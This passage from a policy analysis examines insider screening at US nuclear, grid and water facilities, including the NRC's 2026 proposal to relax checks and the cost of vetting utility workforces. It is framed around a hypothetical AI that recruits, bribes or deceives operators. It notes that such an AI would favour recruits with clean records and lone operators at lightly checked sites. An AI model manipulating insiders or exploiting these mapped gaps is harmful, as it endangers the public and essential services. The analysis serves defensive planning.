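| People tested | 145,797 | 131,417 | 124,398 |
| People testing positive | 1,187 | 1,085 | 1,045 |
| Share testing positive | 0.81% | 0.83% | 0.84% |
| Positives found before access | 69.6% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Positives found by random testing | 17.8% | 21.8% | 22.7% |

In 2025, 1,174 people failed drug or alcohol tests at nuclear plants, the highest total in five years, and companies caught a record 293 trying to cheat (Moltzen, 2026, *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations*). The total was close to 2018's. If the 2020 pattern still held, about 790 failed before they got access and about 270 failed random tests. Screening would then have kept most of them from getting access, although those who failed random tests had already passed every check.

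The cheats matter more for recruitment. Each was willing to break a serious rule to get or keep a job, and the figures include only those whom testers caught. The figures also exclude people whom a plant turned away because of debts, a criminal record or a psychological assessment, so they are weak evidence of how well the rest of the screening works.

Moltzen also describes an operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee who gave a sample for a random test on July 17, 2025, and performed licensed reactor duties two days later. On July 28 the laboratory reported cocaine. He tested positive again two months later, when he tried to regain access. The random test detected his drug use when no supervisor had seen a reason to test him, but the result took eleven days to come back.

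### The insider program and the second person

Section 73.55 requires each plant to run an insider mitigation program that monitors whether people with access remain trustworthy and limits the damage any of them could do. The program combines the plant's access checks and fitness rules with its cybersecurity and physical protection. The section does not generally require two-person control in vital areas, so a worker who has passed the checks may be alone with important equipment.

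Control rooms come closer to two-person control. While a reactor is running, NRC staffing rules require a licensed operator at the controls and a senior operator in the control room. Both understand the plant, so either could recognise a wrong act. But the rules exist for safety and don't require both operators to agree before one moves a switch. The second operator might object in time or might only be able to undo the damage.

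The NRC told Congress that its security inspections in 2025 produced 64 findings, 48 percent fewer than in 2024. Most were of very low significance. The drop isn't good evidence that security improved, because a lapse in government funding paused inspections and the agency was changing how it inspects.

### The 2026 proposal

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations and speed up reactor licensing. The result for security staff and plant workers is NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June. It was not yet final in late October, when gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, described a different rule as the first major reactor rule completed under the order. The main changes to personnel checks are:

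| Subject | Present rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Random drug and alcohol tests per year, most plant employees | 50% of the workforce | 25% |
| Credit checks after access | Every 3 or 5 years | None required |
| Annual supervisor review | Everyone | Only people their supervisor seldom sees |
| Fitness-for-duty refresher training | Every year | Every two years |
| Audit of a plant's access program | Every 2 years | Every 3 years |

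Operators, guards, contractors and certain supervisors would stay at the 50 percent testing rate. The NRC argues that about 35 years of data show few positive tests among other plant employees, while contractors test positive two to three times as often. According to Moltzen, New York State objected that the agency had given no substantive analysis to support the cut, and the main electrical workers' union also criticised the changes.

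The testing rate sets the number of random tests a company performs, and the same employee can be selected more than once. An employee therefore has about a 39 percent chance of at least one random test in a year at a 50 percent rate, and about a 22 percent chance at a 25 percent rate. Lowering the rate from 50 to 25 percent would remove an estimated 12,600 tests a year. Plant employees tested positive 0.32 percent of the time in 2020, so those tests might have caught about 40 people. The number could be lower because the 0.32 percent figure includes tests of workers who already seemed impaired.

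The estimate of forty is small for a workforce this size, but it leaves out people who now avoid drugs because they expect a test, and the low positive rate may partly result from frequent testing. The NRC cut the random testing rate from 100 to 50 percent in 1994. Comparing results before and after that change would be a sensible way to start the analysis New York wants.

Ending the credit rechecks is more relevant to bribery. The NRC says operating experience shows that they add little value and that criminal checks and colleagues are better at revealing problems. It does not say, when making this claim, how many problems the rechecks have found. A technician can fall deep into debt without being arrested, and colleagues may never hear of it. Security clearance programs are moving the other way, toward continuous vetting. The proposal does encourage one kind of continuous monitoring, an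 FBI service that alerts a plant when a worker is arrested, but a bribe would not normally trigger an alert.

The change to supervisor reviews is also doubtful. The NRC would drop the annual review for anyone whose supervisor sees them often enough to form an informed opinion. These supervisors know the most about the person but are also the most likely to have grown fond of them. Filling out a yearly form at least makes them stop and think about the person.

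Parts of the proposal would strengthen the checks. The 2022 drug-testing rule, described in NRC's *Fitness for Duty Programs* (2023), introduced saliva testing as an option. The proposal would let plants use it in every situation, not only when they suspect cheating. Staff watch the person give the saliva sample, so workers couldn't substitute smuggled urine. Very small plants would also have to pool their staff with other sites' staff for random testing, so that workers couldn't guess when the next test was due.

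Another change would let companies escort construction workers instead of putting them in a fitness-for-duty program. The escort must watch the worker directly, but the proposed definition doesn't say that the escort must understand the work. Posting a guard beside a missile technician has the same weakness. Plants could also wait to start the full access program until just before they load fuel into the reactor. The present rule requires most plants to start it before fuel arrives on site. The NRC reasons that unused fuel poses little extra risk until it is about to be loaded. This is true of radiation, but a plant can be sabotaged before it runs, as Koeberg was when Wilkinson's bombs damaged it before startup.

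### Weapons work and the power grid

The Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program, set out in Part 712, is the closest civilian equivalent of the military PRP. It covers people who work with nuclear explosives or have access to large quantities of material usable in a bomb. They need the department's highest clearance, which requires applicants to provide about ten years of personal history. Every year they undergo a supervisor's review, a medical assessment with a psychological evaluation, a management evaluation and a security review. A reactor operator, by comparison, can go five years between psychological assessments. People in the program also have at least one unannounced drug test and one alcohol test a year. Between reviews, supervisors and colleagues must report worrying behaviour.

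The NRC has a clearance rule for some sites that handle special nuclear material, which means plutonium and certain kinds of uranium. The rule, as published on FindLaw, requires these sites to identify every job in which someone could steal material or commit dangerous sabotage alone, with help from a person who lacks the clearance, or by directing or coercing someone else. Power and water companies could use the same test to find their own critical jobs, since it covers the people an insider could involve as well as what he could reach himself.

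NERC's standard CIP-004 sets the personnel rules for the grid. The version that took effect in January 2024, CIP-004-7, covers people with electronic access or unescorted physical access to the most important control systems. The company must confirm their identity, check seven years of criminal history, and repeat the check at least every seven years. It must also train them at least every 15 months. The standard does not require credit checks, drug tests, psychological assessments, or a program in which colleagues watch for changes in behaviour. An operator who was bribed a year after his check could work for six more years before the next one, and that check would probably not reveal the bribe.

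CIP-004 deals well with former employees by requiring companies to remove their remote access and unescorted physical access within 24 hours of their departure. A rule like this could have stopped Wyatt Travnichek in Kansas. But CIP-004's requirement does not cover systems that NERC classes as low-impact, including those at many smaller power stations and substations. An AI that could recruit people at many of these sites at once might do more damage than the classification accounts for.

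### Water companies, Britain and the European Union

Since 2018, federal law has required American water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including deliberate attacks, and to update the assessment every five years. The law does not require them to screen employees or have a second person present. States license operators, but mainly to confirm that they can do the job. A town can therefore assess the risk of sabotage carefully and still give the controls to someone whose background nobody has checked, although some companies run their own checks.

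Britain uses its national vetting system for civil nuclear workers, under the supervision of the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The level of vetting depends on what the person can access. The basic standard confirms identity, recent employment, the right to work and unspent convictions. Higher levels add searches of Security Service records and credit files, and the highest also includes a detailed interview and a review of the person's finances. People with clearance are expected to report major life changes. The system seems to use intelligence records more than the American one does, but formal renewals can be years apart.

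The European Union's 2022 directive on critical entities covers energy and drinking water, among other sectors. Article 14 requires governments to specify when a critical entity may request background checks on people in sensitive roles, people with direct or remote access to its premises or control systems, and candidates for such jobs. The check must at least confirm identity and look for relevant criminal convictions. This gives critical entities a legal way to get information that privacy law might otherwise prevent them from obtaining. The article does not require them to check every operator, and it does not include a system for monitoring behaviour.

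The table compares what US rules require at different posts. Companies can do more.

| Post | Second person | Repeat checks | Behaviour watched between checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launch officer | Both must act | Under the PRP | Yes |
| Nuclear explosives worker, Department of Energy | Yes | Every year | Yes |
| Reactor operator | In the room, but need not approve | Every 3 years | Yes |
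| Other reactor worker with unescorted access | No general rule | Every 5 years | Yes |
| Operator at a major grid control centre | No | Every 7 years | No |
| Staff at a low-impact grid site | No | None under CIP-004 | No |
| Water plant operator | No | None in federal law | No |

Only the first two posts have full two-person control. The two grid and water posts at the bottom have neither control, and they are also where an attacker is most likely to find an operator working alone on a night shift.

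### Whether plant design can replace trust

Reactor developers argue that a plant which stays safe whatever its staff do needs fewer checks on them, and the NRC's proposal largely accepts this. The proposal uses target sets, which are combinations of equipment whose loss would lead to a release of radiation. A company would examine whether the attackers it must plan for could destroy a target set and cause a release that nobody could prevent in time and that would exceed a fixed dose limit.

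If no such set exists, and the company has not relied on operators, alarms or guards to reach that result, the plant could use a lighter access program that drops psychological assessments and replaces full training in observing colleagues with brief advice on reporting odd behaviour. eCFR's *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants* already allows this for qualifying reactors licensed under Part 53, the NRC's new rules for advanced designs, completed in March 2026. The June proposal would open it to other plants. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a separate proposal would adapt the fitness-for-duty rules to microreactors.

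The argument is strong against an AI that tries to recruit operators, because nobody can bribe or deceive a cooling system that works by gravity. If the analysis is right, it also doesn't matter whether two operators would fail together, because the plant doesn't depend on either of them to prevent a release.

The NRC's test concerns radiation, but an attacker may have another goal. The suspected sabotage at Doel 4 was very costly even though it did not endanger the public. An insider who wrecked equipment outside a reactor's safety systems could leave a city short of power for months, even if the reactor passed the test. Regulators who relax the checks because of a plant's design should therefore assess separately what a loss of power would cost.

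Critics also doubt that the proposal will stay limited to plants with safer designs. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, warns in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that owners could greatly weaken their defences against attacks that might cause a meltdown, and says the aim is to save them money. The NRC estimates that the proposal would save the industry $557 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. NRC chairman Ho Nieh replies that the old rules reflect "the threats and technologies of the past".

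The critics are right that many of the changes would apply to existing reactors, which engineers designed without today's security in mind. The cuts to random testing, credit checks and supervisor reviews would apply equally to an old reactor and a new one that can cool itself, so reactor design can't justify them. Justifying them requires evidence that the checks find little, and for the credit checks the NRC has cited experience only in general terms.

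Automatic protection also shifts some of the trust from operators to other people. On the grid, devices called relays disconnect a faulty line without waiting for an operator, which limits what a deceived operator can do. But someone has to choose and load the relays' settings, and a wrong setting may go unnoticed until the next fault. Engineers who decide that a reactor has no target sets are trusted in a similar way. There are far fewer of these people than there are operators, their work is rarely urgent, and a second engineer could check it independently before it takes effect. Applying full two-person control to them would cost less than applying it to everyone in a control room.

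## What it would cost to screen whole infrastructure workforces

Vetting and monitoring America's water and power workers to federal standards would cost roughly $400 million to $7 billion over five years, depending mostly on how many technicians and contractors the government included and how deeply investigators looked into each person. Adding a second person to every shift would cost far more. No official estimate of either cost seems to exist, so these figures come from multiplying public job counts by government prices.

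### People and prices

American water and wastewater plants employed about 131,000 operators in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Water and Wastewater Treatment Plant and System Operators*. The bureau's *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers* lists another 29,800 operators of non-nuclear power plants and 8,600 dispatchers, who control the flow of electricity across the grid. The total is about 170,000 people, excluding 5,200 reactor operators because the NRC's rules already cover them.

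Technicians and contractors are harder to count because the bureau doesn't separate those with access to these plants from everyone else in their trades. The low case leaves them out, while the high case assumes three of them for every operator, which is a guess, and brings the total to 680,000 workers.

A narrower program could cover only chokepoints. About 4,200 water systems serve more than 82 percent of the population, according to EPA statistics cited in fieldsofthought90's *The 50,000 Utility Problem, and What Florida Looks Like From Inside It*. Covering five operators at each of those systems, plus all grid dispatchers, would mean screening about 30,000 people. The program would leave out ordinary power stations, on the assumption that the grid can survive the loss of any one of them.

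DCSA sells background investigations to federal agencies. From October 2026, it charges $197 for Tier 1, the simplest check; $455 for Tier 3, used for Secret clearances; and $5,890 for Tier 5, used for Top Secret (DCSA, 2025). The Pentagon pays $735 for Tier 3 and $6,240 for Tier 5 because its prices include a decision on whether the person passes. The estimate uses the Pentagon's prices because somebody would have to make that decision for a water company too. Continuous vetting, including the pass decision, costs $94.80 per person a year.

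| | Everyone, low case | Everyone, high case | Chokepoints only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 170,000 | 680,000 | 30,000 |
| Investigation | Tier 3 | Tier 5 | Tier 5 |
| First round of investigations | $125 million | $4.2 billion | $187 million |
| Continuous vetting, per year | $16 million | $64 million | $3 million |
| Investigating new hires, per year | $10 million | $339 million | $15 million |
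| Employers' staff time, per year | $31 million | $122 million | $5 million |
| Total over five years | $410 million | $6.9 billion | $300 million |

The table assumes that 8 percent of workers need replacing each year, which matches the bureau's forecast of job openings. It also assumes that employers spend three hours a year on each person, at $60 an hour.

The low case is probably too low. DCSA says its prices do not yet recover its full costs, and it charges another $1,056 if a Tier 3 case needs an in-depth interview. Its planned replacement for Tier 3 costs $1,120 because the price includes the average cost of such extras. Using that price would raise the first round from $125 million to $190 million. None of these products includes the psychological assessment that reactor workers undergo. At $500 per worker, that assessment would add $85 million in the low case and $340 million in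 the high case.

### What three hours a year leaves out

The three-hour figure comes from the Air Force, which had more than 12,000 people in the PRP in 2012 and needed nearly 38,000 hours of work to run the program at its bases (Colón-Francia and Fortner, 2014, *AF improves its personnel reliability program*). Those hours cover work by commanders, unit monitors, and medical and personnel offices.

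These figures apparently leave out background investigations, headquarters work, and the time members spent on interviews, tests and training. Three hours is also surprisingly little for a program in which commanders are supposed to assess their people constantly, so the count may include only paperwork. Even so, an outside review and comments from airmen described the administrative burden as a problem, and the Air Force rewrote its manual to reduce it.

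A water company with two operators lacks the doctors and personnel office that an air base already has, so it would have to pay someone to do the same work. If that work took ten hours per worker each year instead of three, the five-year cost of the low case would nearly double, to about $770 million.

### A second person at small utilities

Investigations cost little compared with wages. The United States has nearly 50,000 community water systems, and more than 91 percent serve 10,000 people or fewer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Water Systems*. At a small plant, one operator may look after everything.

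The median water operator earns $60,020 a year, or about $84,000 if benefits add 40 percent. Adding one day-shift operator at each of the roughly 45,500 small systems would cost $3.8 billion a year and enlarge the workforce by about a third. In a town of 1,000 people, the added operator would cost each resident $84 a year.

Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, so it costs about $420,000 a year. Doing that at every small system would cost $19 billion a year. It would also achieve little. Water systems average fewer than three operators each, even counting those who work at wastewater plants, so many small plants must have nobody on site at night for a second person to watch.

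Small systems are also short of money for basic repairs. Circle of Blue's *Broke and On Their Own* reports that, in an analysis of state data, small and very small systems accounted for 61 percent of projects seeking drinking-water funds.

A shared control room would be much cheaper. If every 50 small systems shared one post, staffed day and night by a qualified person who had to approve dangerous commands, the country would need about 910 posts, at a cost of $380 million a year. But the approver would see only the information sent over the network, and an attacker could try to deceive him with a forged request. Remote approval also wouldn't stop an operator from opening a valve by hand.

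### Delays, refusals and legal limits

Contractors waited 227 days for a Top Secret clearance and 156 days for a Secret one in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). Those figures exclude the slowest tenth of cases. If 13,600 new water and power operators a year each had to wait 156 days, about 5,800 posts would be empty at any time, or 3.4 percent of the total.

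Investigations have become much faster. The Performance Accountability Council reports that by the spring of 2026 they took 60 days for high-risk jobs and 40 for moderate-risk ones. But DCSA's backlog rose over the same period, from 98,000 cases in January to more than 152,000. Sending DCSA another 170,000 cases at once would more than double the backlog, so the government would have to phase in a new program over several years.

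About 80 percent of people in federal vetting start work after a preliminary decision, before the full investigation is finished. The PRP allows this for only one member of a two-person team. A plant with a single operator could not follow that rule, and would have to leave the post empty or let a newcomer work alone before the investigation was finished.

Some experienced workers would fail the screening. If 2 percent of the 170,000 did, utilities would lose 3,400 people, a quarter of the number they hire in a normal year. New operators take a long time to train, and a small town might lose the only person who knows its plant.

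The law also limits how employers may screen workers. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, medical questions to current staff generally have to be job-related and necessary for the business. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires employers to get a worker's written permission before obtaining a credit report, and several states further restrict employers' use of credit history. Private companies usually have to bargain with a union before they introduce drug tests for existing staff. The Constitution restricts random drug testing by public employers, including the local governments that employ 74 percent of water operators. Congress could override some of these limits, as it did for nuclear plants, but it would have to justify doing so for workers at very small water systems.

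### What port workers' cards have bought

American ports already have the nearest thing to such a program. Since 2007 the government has issued the Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC), a fingerprint-bearing card that workers need to enter secure areas without an escort. GAO's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2026) reports that about 2.3 million people hold one. Each card costs $124 for five years, and the fees cover nearly all of the program's costs, which were about $315 million over five years.

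The card is also quick to get. The Department of Homeland Security's *Results from the Assessment of the Risk Mitigation Value* (2020) reports that more than half of applicants are approved within two days and that 99 percent of decisions take less than 30 days. About 98 percent of applicants qualify, although nobody knows how many people with criminal records never apply. At the same fee, cards for all 680,000 workers in the high case would cost $84 million every five years.

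The check is cheap because it covers little. Officials compare applicants with terrorist, criminal and immigration records, and keep checking afterwards, but they do not look at debts or ask colleagues about behaviour. An assessment for the department found that the program was strongest against known or suspected terrorists who need regular access to a port, and that it would miss an attacker with a clean history. An AI recruiter would probably prefer such people, since they can keep their jobs.

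The researchers could not measure how many attacks the program prevents, because attacks on ports are rare. For one part of the program, a rule requiring electronic card readers at high-risk sites, they calculated how often it would have to prevent an attack to justify its cost of $37.7 million a year. It would have to prevent one every 54 years if each attack did $2 billion of damage, or one every 195 years if each did $7.3 billion. They doubted that the readers would prevent attacks even that often.

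The same method gives a rough estimate of when vetting would be worth its cost in water and power. If a serious insider attack cost $2 billion, vetting everyone would have to prevent about one attack every 24 years to break even under the low cost estimate, and one every year and a half under the high estimate. Vetting only the workers at chokepoints would have to prevent one every 33 years.

### Who belongs on the list

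Screening fewer people saves money only if someone can decide who needs screening, and similar decisions have proved hard at ports. The Coast Guard has been trying since 2009 to settle which sites need card readers. A 2022 RAND study found that many sites the Coast Guard had classed as free of especially dangerous cargo had reported such cargo in other government data. RAND suggested using a risk model from a federal chemical-security program, but that program's legal authority then expired and its staff left, so the Coast Guard could not run a trial. Sites with dangerous cargo now have until 2029 to install readers, 11 years later than first planned. GAO found that the Coast Guard still had no detailed plan for finalising the list of sites that need them.

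EPA notes that larger water systems already have to make risk assessments, which give water companies a better starting point. Each assessment could list the jobs in which one person could cause serious harm. The government would need to guard the combined list closely, because an adversary could use it to choose whom to approach.

### Everyone, chokepoints or equipment

Supporters of screening everyone can argue that any map will have gaps and that an AI could look for them. Continuous vetting is also cheap. DCSA is offering a basic version for low-risk jobs at $40.20 per worker a year, which would cost about $27 million a year for all 680,000 workers. But screening more people produces more false alarms, and the records show little about a bribe paid in cryptocurrency or a worker who has been deceived.

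Screening only the people at chokepoints would cost less and allow much closer attention to each person. In the table, investigating 30,000 people at the Top Secret level costs less over five years than investigating 170,000 at the Secret level. The money saved could pay for supervisors with time to get to know their staff.

A simple calculation shows how strong this argument is. Suppose that screening a worker costs C a year, that it stops a share s of harmful acts, and that each act would cost H. Screening pays for itself if the worker's yearly chance of committing such an act is greater than:

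C / (s × H)

In the low case, screening costs about $480 per worker a year. If it stopped a quarter of harmful acts and each act cost $10 million, it would pay for itself for workers with more than a 1 in 5,200 chance of attempting one in a given year. At a chokepoint, screening costs about $2,000 per worker a year, but a harmful act might cost $1 billion, so the break-even chance falls to 1 in 125,000. The 25 percent and the damage figures are assumptions, but even large errors in them would not close the gap between the two results.

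Equipment changes, such as fitting a chemical pump too small to poison the water, would protect against people whom no screening can identify. A change that removed the need for a second person around the clock would save each site $420,000 a year, so a site could spend up to $4.2 million on it and recover the money within ten years.

But equipment also has problems. Some readers at ports could not read the fingerprints of workers who handle chemicals, and one port committee reported spending $500,000 to replace more than 100 readers that a government software change had made obsolete. RAND found that the readers would cost 1.6 to 1.7 times the official estimate. A limit that blocks a dangerous command could also block an operator who needs that command in an emergency.

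On present evidence, equipment changes should come first where they are cheap, followed by close screening of the people who could still do great harm. The case for fully investigating everyone else is weak unless someone shows that such investigations uncover much.

A survey of 100 randomly chosen water systems would test this ranking. Engineers would list every job in which one person could cause lasting harm, record whether that person could do it remotely, and price the equipment that would prevent it. The survey would estimate the share of systems with such a job to within about 10 percentage points. If most have one, the estimate of 30,000 people is too low, and chokepoint screening would cost nearly as much as screening everyone. The government could also offer free Tier 3 investigations to 2,000 volunteers at the same plants and count how many turned up a serious problem that the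 employer did not already know about. Volunteers would probably have less to hide than their colleagues, so the rate across the whole workforce would probably be higher.
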